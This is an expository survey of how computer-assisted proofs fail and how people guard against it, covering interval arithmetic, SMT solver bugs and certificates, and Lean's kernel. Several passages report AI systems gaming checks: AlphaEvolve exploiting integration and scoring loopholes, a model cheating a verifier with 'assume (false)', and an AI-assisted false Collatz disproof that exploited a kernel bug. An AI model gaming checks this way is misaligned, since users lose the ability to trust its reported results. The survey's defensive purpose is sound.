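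An ordinary simulation could not have settled the question, because small rounding errors grow in a chaotic system until the computed path no longer resembles the true one. Tucker instead followed whole sets of solutions for a short time. The program divides part of a plane into small rectangles and, for each one, computes a region guaranteed to contain the points where solutions starting in that rectangle next cross the plane. If all these regions lie within the area covered by the rectangles, no solution starting there can escape. The program also bounds how much the flow stretches small distances. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* describes the geometric model that Tucker set out to match, in which the return to the plane reduces to a function on [−1, 1] with one break and a slope above √2. Each application of this function therefore moves two nearby points on the same side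 of the break at least 41 per cent further apart.

Solutions that pass very close to the equilibrium at the origin can take arbitrarily long to come back, so no finite integration covers them all. Tucker handled them with a separate analytical argument.

In more than one dimension, enclosures can also grow through the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the flow turns a square by 45 degrees and the program encloses the result in an upright square, whose sides are √2 times as long. After eight such steps the true square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Small rectangles and short integration times limit this growth.

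Immler (2015) notes that Tucker's C++ programs were not formally verified and that Tucker found and fixed some bugs in them. Tucker also published a smaller program that fills every rectangle with points, follows them with a standard numerical method and compares the results with the enclosures. This comparison would probably reveal a gross error, but it would not reveal an endpoint that was wrong in the last digit.

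### How a false result gets through

Overestimation in a correct interval program can make the result too wide, but at worst the program reaches no verdict. A program can accept a false inequality only if an enclosure omits a value it should contain or the final step interprets the enclosure incorrectly.

A failed interval test is easy to misread as proof of the opposite inequality. If p has the enclosure [−0.581, 0.621], the test "is p certainly at least 0?" fails, and so does "is p certainly below 0?". A program that accepts whatever it cannot refute would accept both p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0. A safe comparison checks the endpoint least favorable to the claim. For instance, *Contact Geometry of the Restricted Three-Body Problem on S²* (2024) accepts z > t only if the lower endpoint of z exceeds t.

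Outward rounding often depends on a processor setting that selects the direction of rounding. If another library resets it to round to nearest, the program computes 1/3 as an interval whose endpoints are the same number, slightly below 1/3. The interval then doesn't contain 1/3, and the user gets no warning. Worker threads that started before the program changed the setting can cause the same fault.

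Compilers can also undo the rounding. To add two intervals that are single points a and b, the program computes a + b twice, once rounding down and once rounding up. A compiler that ignores the change of rounding direction may treat the second calculation as a repeat of the first and reuse the first result. The upper endpoint is then too low, even though the source code is correct.

Standard mathematical libraries are another weak point. They usually compute sines and exponentials accurately to about the last digit, but often without a proven error bound. Widening the result by one unit in the last place is a guess unless someone has proved that one unit is enough. Arb's functions use proven bounds.

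An error can enter even before the first operation. If a user types 0.1 and the programming language converts it to binary, the interval library receives a number about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ too large, and the interval it builds from that single number does not contain 0.1. Similarly, the stored version of 0.9 is slightly too large, so the example interval [0.9, 1.1] does not contain 0.9 once it is stored. Passing the decimal to the library as text, or as the fraction 9/10, avoids this because the library can then round it outwards.

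Finally, every enclosure may be correct but the pieces may not cover the whole domain. A loop that stops one step early leaves a gap, and a check of the cubic on [−1, 10] proves nothing about x = 11. *Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* (2026), which disproves a conjecture about a quantum optimisation algorithm, takes precautions against several of these faults. The proof bounds a function of four variables on many boxes. It encloses each box in a ball whose radius is rounded up, and rounds every bound outwards again when reading it from Arb. An independent checker then repeats the verification with a different library, mpmath, which stores an interval's endpoints instead of its midpoint and radius. Using a second library is good protection against a bug in the first, but if both runs used the same list of boxes, neither would reveal a missing box unless the checker also tested that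 the boxes cover the domain.

The theorem behind the code can itself be wrong. Makino and Berz proposed shrink wrapping to reduce the wrapping effect in Taylor models. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives examples that point to a flaw in their theorem and its proof, one that perfect outward rounding would not have exposed. The paper also presents a corrected version.

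### Formally verified interval libraries

A formally verified library comes with a machine-checked proof that its operations have the inclusion property. An early example is the library of Taylor models for the proof assistant PVS. Its developers used PVS because ordinary libraries contain bugs however carefully people specify and test them. They built on an earlier PVS interval library and found that simple intervals or low-degree Taylor models were enough for many proofs.

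Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, certified Tucker's computations with an algorithm verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. This required formal proofs about differential equations and about the map that sends each point of the plane to its trajectory's next crossing. The solver uses *affine arithmetic*, which keeps the first-order dependence on each source of uncertainty, like the calculation with e above. It splits sets that grow too large and adapts its step size. The final program runs on Tucker's original input data, so Immler did not have to design a new computation.

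Verification of this kind removes most of the numerical code from the trusted base, but the proof assistant, the compiler and the encoding of the function must still be trusted. It also helps with coverage if the final theorem states the inequality for the whole domain, because a missing piece then leaves the proof incomplete. Unverified code remains common, and language models now help to write it. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) used Google's Gemini to optimise the Python code of a computer-assisted proof, and the author then reviewed the result. A reviewer of such code has to look for faults that leave the output looking normal, such as a misplaced conversion of 0.1.

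### AlphaEvolve and weak numerical checks

Many numerical checks test a condition only at sample points, so they don't guarantee that it holds between them. Suppose a checker tests whether a polynomial is nonnegative on [0, 2] by evaluating it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, ..., 1.9. The polynomial p(x) − 0.01 is negative near x = 1 but positive at all of these points, so it passes the check. An optimiser rewarded for lowering the polynomial would keep subtracting until the value at 0.9 reached zero, giving p(x) − 0.019.

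In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and a scoring program to select the best ones. The researchers report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited loopholes instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose from replacing a global constraint, such as positivity, with a discrete version.

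Their first problem concerned how large the integral of f(x)f(x + t) can stay for every shift t between 0 and 1, relative to the square of the total size of f. Earlier work had placed the best constant between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually found a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. Numerical integration samples a function at finitely many points, so it can be badly wrong when the function has narrow spikes between them.

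Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. This restriction closes the loophole because a program can integrate a step function by adding finitely many terms, so no part of the function goes unchecked between sample points. They used step functions for several related problems and improved the known bounds.

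In another case, the score was wrong even though every sampled point was right. The problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph with a given share of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graph-like objects, each giving a point with edge density ρ and triangle density t. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. AlphaEvolve then achieved a smaller area than the one under the true optimal curve, because the curve bulges upwards in places and the search had positioned the points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

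The team fixed this by replacing the straight lines with proven bounds. When the edge density rises from ρ to ρ′, the minimum triangle density cannot fall and rises by at most 3(ρ′ − ρ). Each point therefore gives a valid upper bound along a horizontal line to its left and along a line of slope 3 to its right. When the score was the area under the lowest of these lines at each density, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. Like an enclosure, the new score also covers the values between the samples. The team noticed the fault because they already knew the optimal curve, and an open problem has no known answer to check against.

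Several other remedies depended on the problem:

- For test functions whose last change of sign mattered, the team compared a fast floating-point verifier, which it called leaky, with a slower one in rational arithmetic. A related problem on sphere packing needed extended precision and rational arithmetic.
- For infinite cylinders that must all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could exploit numerical inaccuracies, so the program required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100.
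- For polynomials that should stay nearly constant in size on the unit circle, the search used a coarse set of points, and the team checked the results on finer sets afterwards. This is weaker protection, since Roeling's false value had also survived finer grids.

The team was stricter with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry libraries accumulated errors that were hard to control over thousands of intersections, so the program represented the sofa as a cloud of points, moved it in very small steps and rigorously checked which points stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a lower bound on the number of small cells that never left the corridor, and so a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84 for the same object. The guaranteed volume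 is still larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.7391 and 1.7699.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, also had to close loopholes while using AlphaEvolve, and so preferred several short experiments to one long run. Many of the scores use the worst result over several random relabellings of the same object, so a program gains nothing by exploiting one convenient labelling. This makes the check harder to exploit but proves nothing about untested relabellings.

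Some of AlphaEvolve's results still lack a proof. A *spherical design* is a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted sets of points with a total error below 10⁻⁸, and by this standard they found smaller designs than those in the literature, including one with 198 points for degree 19. But the definition requires an error of exactly 0, and a small error does not prove that an exact design exists nearby. They describe the sets as high-precision candidates and leave certification, for example with Arb and a fixed-point method, to future work.

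AlphaEvolve's arrangement of seven touching cylinders of equal radius is also only approximate, with an error of about 10⁻²³ after two hours. An earlier team had already proved that seven is possible, using computations that took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. The problem has 22 free parameters and 21 conditions, so one could fix a parameter and try a Krawczyk test on the rest. If the test succeeded, it would prove that an exact arrangement exists close to AlphaEvolve's approximate one.

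## When can an SMT solver's answer be trusted?

To prove the cubic inequality with an SMT solver, one searches for a counterexample. The solver receives the negation of the claim,

x ≥ −1 and p(x) < 0,

and decides whether any real number x satisfies both conditions. If none does, it answers *unsat*, which proves the claim. If it answers *sat*, it also returns a *model*, here a value of x that refutes the claim. If it answers *unknown* or runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

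A solver can reach the correct answer, unsat, with exact arithmetic. A polynomial changes sign only at a root, so the roots −1 and 1 divide the real line into three open intervals, and p has constant sign on each. At −2, 0 and 2, one point from each interval, p equals −9, 1 and 3, so p is negative only to the left of −1, where the first condition fails. The double root, which interval arithmetic could not handle, causes no trouble because the solver represents roots exactly. The method extends to several variables and can decide any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, but its running time grows very fast with the number of variables. Over the integers, no algorithm can decide every polynomial equation, so every solver must fail to answer in some cases.

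### How a solver combines logic and arithmetic

Most queries mix logical cases with several kinds of mathematics. A *SAT solver*, which handles only true-or-false variables, searches through the cases, and *theory solvers* for arithmetic, equality and so on check whether each case is possible. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, describe a small SMT solver of this design and explain it with a program that finds an upper bound for a list a of whole numbers. Before step i, the program holds a number u that is at least as large as every earlier entry. It then sets v to a[i] if a[i] > u, and to u otherwise. The claim is that v is at least as large as every entry up to and including a[i], and its negation is that some position j < i + 1 has a[j] > v. A simplified search runs as follows:

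1. The solver replaces each elementary condition, such as j < i or a[i] > u, with a true-or-false variable.
2. The SAT solver tries j < i. What the program knows about u, applied to position j, gives a[j] ≤ u.
3. If a[i] > u, then v = a[i], and the arithmetic solver finds the contradiction a[j] ≤ u < a[i] = v < a[j]. It returns a *clause*, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold, and this clause rules the case out.
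4. If a[i] ≤ u, then v = u, which contradicts a[j] ≤ u and a[j] > v. So j < i must be false.
5. That leaves i ≤ j < i + 1, and hence j = i, because both are whole numbers. The equality solver infers that a[j] = a[i]. But v is at least a[i] in both branches, so a[j] > v is impossible.
6. The clauses now exclude every assignment of true and false, and the solver answers unsat.

Step 2 needs some luck or guidance, because the assumption about u covers every earlier position and the solver has to choose which one to use. Program verifiers therefore supply patterns to guide which instances the solver tries. A solver that never tries the right instance can time out on a true claim.

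### Errors in the query

If the encoder drops the condition x ≥ −1 from the cubic query, the solver returns sat with a model such as x = −2, where p(x) = −9. Anyone who reads the model can easily find the mistake, because −2 is outside the range of the claim.

An extra assumption is more dangerous. Suppose the encoder keeps x ≥ −1 but also copies in x³ ≤ −8 from another lemma. The second condition forces x ≤ −2, so no x satisfies both, and the solver accepts every claim about such an x. It would "prove" that p(x) ≥ 100, although p(0) = 1. This is called *vacuous success*, and the output looks exactly like that of a real proof.

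Program verifiers such as Verus and Dafny, which turn claims about code into SMT queries, let a programmer write "assume (false)", after which every claim passes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that a model in one earlier project learned to cheat the verifier this way, and that another project rejected 12 per cent of its AI-written candidate proofs as unsafe.

Running the solver on the assumptions alone, without the negated claim, tests whether they are consistent. If it answers unsat, the assumptions contradict one another and the proof is worthless. If it answers sat, they are consistent, though they may not be the ones the author intended. The solver often answers unknown when the assumptions concern infinitely many objects. It is then worth submitting a claim known to be false, because if the solver proves it, the assumptions contradict one another.

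The solver's answer also depends on the type of number the encoder declares. The claim x + 1 > x is true for every integer, so the solver returns unsat for its negation. But an 8-bit signed number runs from −128 to 127, and on most machines adding 1 to 127 gives −128. If the encoder declares x as an 8-bit number, the solver returns sat with x = 127. Both answers are correct for their encodings, but if the program uses 8-bit numbers and the encoder declares integers, a false claim about the program will pass the check.

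In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, a number divided by zero may take any value, as Winterer, Zhang and Su explain in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). If an encoder states that p(x)/(x − 1)² = x + 1 for every x, the solver can refute it with x = 1 by choosing a value other than 2 for 0/0. A computer algebra system may lose this exception when it cancels the factor (x − 1)².

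### Why unsat needs more evidence than sat

When a formula has no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), anyone can usually check a model by substituting its values. CVC4, the predecessor of the widely used solver cvc5, once returned a = −3/2 and b = −1/2 as a solution of ab = 1, according to Winterer and colleagues. Their product is 3/4. The equation does have solutions, so the answer sat was right but the model was wrong. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reports a case where the answer itself was wrong. Z3, the other leading solver, returned integers a and b as a solution to a condition equivalent to ab = 6.95232, which no integers satisfy. Substitution exposes both kinds of error.

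Validating a solver's models also works on a large scale. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports 6,661 runs that produced wrong models during a search through solver settings. These runs clustered around a few combinations of options. The test program validated the models, and when a change of settings produced a wrong one, the program rejected that change for that class of problems.

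An unsat answer comes with no variable assignment that the user can substitute into the formula to check it. Because the user has negated the claim, a wrong unsat also leads them to accept a false claim, while a wrong sat only casts doubt on a true one. The user can either require a proof of the unsat answer or trust the solver, which means trusting a lot of code. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, excluding blank lines, comments and tests.

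### What bug hunts have found

Researchers look for solver bugs by *fuzzing*: they generate many formulas and check for crashes, wrong models and disagreements between solvers. Winterer and colleagues took existing formulas and replaced one operator with another of the same type, for example "different" with "equal". They ran the results through Z3 and CVC4 for a year from September 2019 and reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819. Of these, 184 were *soundness bugs*, where the solver returns sat for an unsatisfiable formula or unsat for a satisfiable one. In one of them, Z3 returned unsat for the condition that 2a/a, a/a and 1 are all equal, even though SMT-LIB's rule for division by zero allows this at a = 0.

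*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate conditions. The tool inserted these conditions into formulas that had triggered earlier bugs. About ten million tests led to 45 bug reports, covering 35 crashes, six invalid models and four soundness bugs. When one solver answered sat and another unsat, the tool evaluated the formula using the first solver's model. If the formula came out true, the unsat answer was wrong. Most of the bugs affected only development versions, but three had been in Z3 for more than six years.

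Maltsis and Winterer had a language model mark the types of expressions in existing files, then swapped expressions of the same type without calling the model again. Their six-month campaign covered 21 input languages. The table compares their results for SMT solvers with those of the other two campaigns and two earlier fuzzers, YinYang and STORM. The figures for YinYang and STORM come from Winterer and colleagues.

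| Campaign | Confirmed in Z3 | Confirmed in CVC4 or cvc5 | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | 39 | 9 | 30 |
| STORM | 27 | 0 | 21 |
| Winterer and colleagues | 578 | 241 | 184 |
| Sun and colleagues | 25 | 18 | 4 (of 45 reported) |
| Maltsis and Winterer | 18 | 19 | at least 1 |

The smaller bug counts from recent fuzzing campaigns don't measure how much more reliable the solvers have become, because the campaigns used different tests and ran for different lengths of time. Developers had also fixed most of the bugs found by earlier tools before the later campaigns began. The counts also don't give the chance that an unsat answer to an ordinary query is wrong, because fuzzers choose formulas that are likely to trigger bugs. Many bugs don't affect correctness. *ELFuzz* (2025) found five in cvc5, all of them crashes, endless loops or a flaw in an error message.

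Wrong unsat answers do turn up in ordinary use, however. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that a team found while testing a verifier for cryptographic programs. The arithmetic was modulo a large prime, and the formula reduced to

w₁ + 2w₀ = 4,

which has the solution w₀ = 0, w₁ = 4. The solver answered unsat. It had treated the left-hand side as a two-digit binary number, which can be at most 3, without first checking that w₀ and w₁ were restricted to 0 and 1. The repair moved six lines of code so that this check came first, and it entered cvc5 on 27 February 2026. Until then, any tool that relied on this part of cvc5 could have declared a faulty program safe.

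Philipp reports more wrong unsat answers from November 2026. Z3, in its default settings, answered unsat when asked for a set B inside {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four elements, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is one. Two other solvers, Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, handled the scope of a variable name incorrectly and answered unsat to the same satisfiable formula. A fuzzer that compared only those two would have found no disagreement.

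### Certificates for Boolean problems

A certificate for unsat lists clauses that follow from the original ones and ends with the *empty clause*, which nothing can satisfy. Philipp gives a small example with two true-or-false variables, here called A and B, and four clauses:

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or B
4. not A or not B

The first step of the proof adds clause 5, which consists of A alone, with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes A is false. Clause 1 then forces B to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The next step adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 forces A to be true, clause 3 then forces B to be true, and this makes clause 4 false, so no assignment satisfies clauses 1 to 4.

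The LRAT proof format includes hints that identify the clauses needed to check each step. The older DRAT format leaves out these hints, so its checker has to search for the clauses. Both formats also allow steps that don't follow logically from earlier clauses, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, if numbers must be divided into two interchangeable parts, a proof may assume that one chosen number is in the first part.

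The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is of this kind, and it shows how large such proofs can get. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², but that those from 1 to 7,825 cannot. For each triple, the encoding has one clause that prevents all three numbers from being in the first part and another that does the same for the second. Checking the division of the first 7,824 numbers takes a second. Proving that the first 7,825 cannot be divided this way took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the DRAT proof fills almost 200 terabytes. The team published a 68-gigabyte certificate that others can use to reconstruct the proof.

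*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, by a checker with its own machine-checked proof of correctness. Solving the problem again took 508 processor days, converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. Converting and checking together took nearly seven times as much processor time as solving, and the converted proof filled 389 terabytes. Even after this check, the theorem still depends on the encoding being right.

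Most proofs are far smaller, and checkers have become faster. Philipp tested a formally verified LRAT checker on 206 proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, and it accepted all of them. On the larger proofs, it matched the speed of a fast unverified checker when both used a single thread. The timings are rough because they come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

A certificate is only as reliable as its checker, and Philipp found three widely used checkers that accepted false proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One accepted the final step even when the step's hints led to no contradiction. Another, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it took −010 ("variable 10 is false") to mean −8 ("variable 8 is false") and wrongly found a contradiction with "variable 8 is true".

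Even a verified checker can report the wrong result. One version of Philipp's checker passed verification even though the calls that report acceptance and rejection were swapped, so it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. Philipp then extended the verification to cover those calls.

### Certificates for SMT

An SMT certificate must also justify the steps that involve arithmetic and other theories. For linear inequalities, the certificate can be a list of multipliers, and the checker only has to multiply and add. In the upper-bound example, the arithmetic solver was given a[j] ≤ u, u < v and v < a[j]. With a multiplier of 1 for each, the inequalities add up to the contradiction 0 < 0. For the cubic, a certificate could rewrite p(x) as (x − 1)²(x + 1) and then apply a rule about the signs of products.

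Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write certificates with steps like these, along with steps for equalities and for choosing instances. Where Z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a hole, which always fails the check. The agents also wrote the checkers and their correctness proofs, while a human reviewed the specifications. All 3,726 queries from 20 program packages passed, 3,710 in two separately written checkers and the other 16 through a different process for bit-level arithmetic.

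Checking took about as long in total as the original verification, but the ratio varied between packages. For one package, checking took 545 seconds and the original verification took 75. The complete coverage of these packages is weak evidence about coverage of other code, because the format was designed for them, and they include the checkers themselves.

Existing solvers use several other proof formats, of which Alethe is a common one. *PICID* (2025) describes Carcara, a checker for Alethe proofs, as mature but not formally verified. The solver cvc5 can write Alethe and other formats, but *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) notes that the translations into proof assistants do not yet support every step.

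Shah and colleagues' solver, Sundance, uses a simpler method. Its theory solvers influence the search only by adding clauses, so Sundance can record each one as it is added. A SAT proof checker then confirms the Boolean steps, and a separate check covers each theory clause. Sundance has 13,612 lines of code.

Producing proofs can slow a solver down. Shah and colleagues ran 4,086 Verus queries that they had not used during development. Z3 solved nearly all of them without proofs, but with proofs it solved 82.7 per cent within 10 seconds and 97.7 per cent within 60. Sundance, which always produces a proof, solved 86.7 and 90.2 per cent within the same limits. The comparison favours Z3 without proofs, because every query came from a project already verified that way. A query that times out only because of proof production is inconclusive, so the solver settles fewer queries.

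A solver can also produce a valid proof for the wrong problem. An SMT-LIB script may add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it before the next query. Philipp found that Sundance ignored the withdrawal. If the problem was contradictory only because of the withdrawn assumption, Sundance still answered unsat, and its proof was correct only for the problem with that assumption included. The checker must therefore read the original script itself and confirm that every assumption in the proof is still in force at that query.

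That reading can also go wrong. A reviewer of Philipp's system wrote a symbol that two parts of the system split up differently, and a spurious query passed every check. After the repair, the two parts agreed on two million randomly generated or altered inputs.

Certificates don't protect against errors in the program that writes the queries. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus he used that let an ordinary program prove a false claim. In each case the query is unsatisfiable, so the certificate is valid, but the query doesn't express the claim.

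### Replaying the proof in a proof assistant

A user who already trusts a proof assistant can have it check the solver's reasoning. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates a Lean goal into an SMT query and sends it to the solver cvc5. If cvc5 answers unsat, the tool rebuilds cvc5's proof step by step in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the result, so the user doesn't have to trust the translation or cvc5.

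Lean-SMT's main limit is its coverage of the cvc5 proof format. It supports about 200 of the format's more than 662 proof rules, chosen to cover the most common goals, and leaves the user to prove any step it cannot rebuild. Mohamed and colleagues found it generally less than ten times slower than unverified checkers.

Replay also catches differences between SMT-LIB's logic and Lean's. SMT-LIB assumes that every type has at least one member, so "every G is green" implies "some G is green". Lean allows empty types, for which the first statement is true and the second is false. If a step depends on a type having a member, Lean-SMT accepts the step only when Lean can establish that the type has one.

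When a Lean file uses an SMT solver, Lean's kernel has not necessarily checked the solver's answer. *crush* (2026), another tool for Lean, can either accept the answer without a checked proof or require a proof that the kernel has checked. Native evaluation is an intermediate option for large Boolean proofs. It runs the checker as compiled code, which is much faster, but the result then also depends on Lean's compiler being correct. *count-catcher* (2026) reports that a related tool can check a refutation in Lean's kernel alone but uses native evaluation for larger instances.

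## What does a proof assistant guarantee, and how has it accepted false proofs?

Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether a mathematician, an SMT solver or a language model produced it. These lines, which use Lean's mathematics library Mathlib, prove the cubic inequality:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
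  have h2 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) h2
```

The first two lines, up to `:= by`, are the statement. The line labelled h1 gives the correct factorisation, which is proved by `ring`. This is a *tactic*, a program that looks for a proof, and it handles polynomial identities. Another tactic, `linarith`, proves the linear inequality h2. The last two lines replace the polynomial by its factorised form and apply a library theorem, `mul_nonneg`, which states that the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. If h1 had the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, `ring` would fail and Lean would report an error.

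### From source text to the kernel

The source text leaves out most of the proof. For example, it does not specify that the 1 is a real number rather than a whole number, and it contains none of the algebra behind `ring`. A large program called the *elaborator* works out these details and runs the tactics. It produces a *proof term*, a single expression that contains every step, and passes it to the kernel.

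In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. The kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program does not multiply a number by a date. For instance, the function `mul_nonneg` takes proofs of 0 ≤ a and 0 ≤ b and returns a proof of 0 ≤ ab. In the last line it receives proofs of 0 ≤ (x − 1)² and 0 ≤ x + 1, so the kernel accepts the result as a proof of 0 ≤ (x − 1)²(x + 1). The argument with the wrong factorisation would need a proof of 0 ≤ x − 1, which does not follow from x ≥ −1.

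The kernel must also check by computation whether two expressions are equal, because a proof about 2 + 2 should count as a proof about 4. It must also process *inductive types*, which are definitions that build objects step by step, as the whole numbers are built from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a *recursor*, the rule that justifies proofs by induction. A faulty recursor can make false statements provable. Several of the bugs described below involved inductive types or the equality test.

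The elaborator and the tactics can contain bugs without endangering the result. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) and Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) both mention fixes to automatic tactics that had produced proofs the kernel rejected. Users of those tactics lost time, but the kernel didn't accept any false theorems as a result.

### Axioms and missing proofs

A proof term may use *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to choose an element from any nonempty type, and the third makes related objects equal in a quotient. The Lean Language Reference describes all three as benign.

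A user can also write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then gives a warning and records the gap as an axiom called sorryAx. Suppose a file states the false factorisation as a lemma for every real x, with `sorry` as its proof. Setting x = 0 gives 1 = −1, from which every statement follows, including the cubic inequality and its negation. The kernel would accept proofs of both, because each follows correctly from what the file assumed.

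The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier lemmas. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, part of the proof is missing. Any other unfamiliar name is an assumption the reader has to assess. Rute accepts that an axiom could reasonably stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

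### Why a small kernel was meant to be enough

The de Bruijn criterion calls for trusted code small enough for people to get right, but Lean's kernel now does more than it used to. According to a timeline by Broekhoff (2025), Lean 4, officially released in 2023, added several extensions to the kernel. To run fast enough, the kernel passes arithmetic on large numbers to an external library, GMP, and stores the results of earlier equality tests.

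Some proof assistants leave less to the kernel than Lean does. HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL construct inductive types from simpler definitions outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction normally makes a proof fail. Lean's kernel accepts inductive types directly and has to check all their conditions itself. Leaving less to the kernel still doesn't guarantee soundness. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about a false Lean proof, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

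A soundness bug in a proof assistant usually shows up as a proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. Anyone who proves `False` can prove any other theorem in a line or two.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

A Lean file is also a program. When Lean builds it, its tactics can carry out any action on the computer, and the file can change Lean's notation or even the code that processes the word `theorem`. A file that displays the cubic inequality may therefore have proved something else. The Lean Language Reference recommends a series of increasingly strict checks, starting with looking for the blue ticks in Lean's editor and then printing the list of axioms.

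The next check is lean4checker, a tool that reads the compiled proofs and runs them through the kernel again. It catches tactics that have added a theorem to Lean's internal records without proof. But it doesn't check that the compiled files have a valid structure, and a determined attacker could exploit that.

For an AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed, the strictest option is a tool called comparator. Together with a second kernel, it works as follows:

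1. Someone the user trusts writes the statement in a separate file, the *challenge*.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment from which the submitted code should not be able to reach the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data that cannot run code.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the data and compares the proved statement with the challenge.
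5. It rejects the proof if it depends on axioms that the user has not allowed.
6. Lean's kernel checks the exported proofs from the beginning.
7. An independently written kernel checks them again.

If a submission redefined the symbol ≤, or proved the cubic inequality only for x ≥ 2, it would fail at step 4.

In December 2025, Rute thought comparator was in beta at best. An edition of the Lean Language Reference described the second kernel as planned, but by summer 2026 the developers were advising users who might face malicious proofs to run nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

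After all seven steps, the user still relies on the consistency of Lean's logic, on comparator and its sandbox, and on at least one kernel checking this proof correctly. The challenge must also express the intended claim, and no kernel can check that it does.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the "disproof".

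The developers later published an account of the failure, which a forum user quotes at length (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler auxiliary one before checking it. The translation dropped any parameter that the construction didn't use, so the kernel never checked what the proof had put there. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so only a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel can exploit the bug.

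The nanoda kernel checked that parameter but had an unrelated bug. It did not verify a structure's name when a proof extracted one of the structure's fields. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official kernel never examined and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs surfaced together because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

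On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a small proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026), released the same day, warn that the bug worked even against comparator and urge users to update nanoda as well. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) gives the kernel flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

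### Other routes to a false theorem

Failures of this kind predate the Collatz case. In 2022 nanoda caught a bug in the way Lean's official kernel handled large numbers. In March 2026 an experiment by Stérin produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and three across two other Lean checkers. The search for bugs in Rocq had more hints from experts, so these counts are not evidence that Lean is safer than Rocq.

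The next table covers faults that Lean's developers repaired between July and September 2026, each of which could have led to a false theorem.

| Version and date of repair | Part that failed | What would still have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel's check for stray variables in certain definitions | Comparator |
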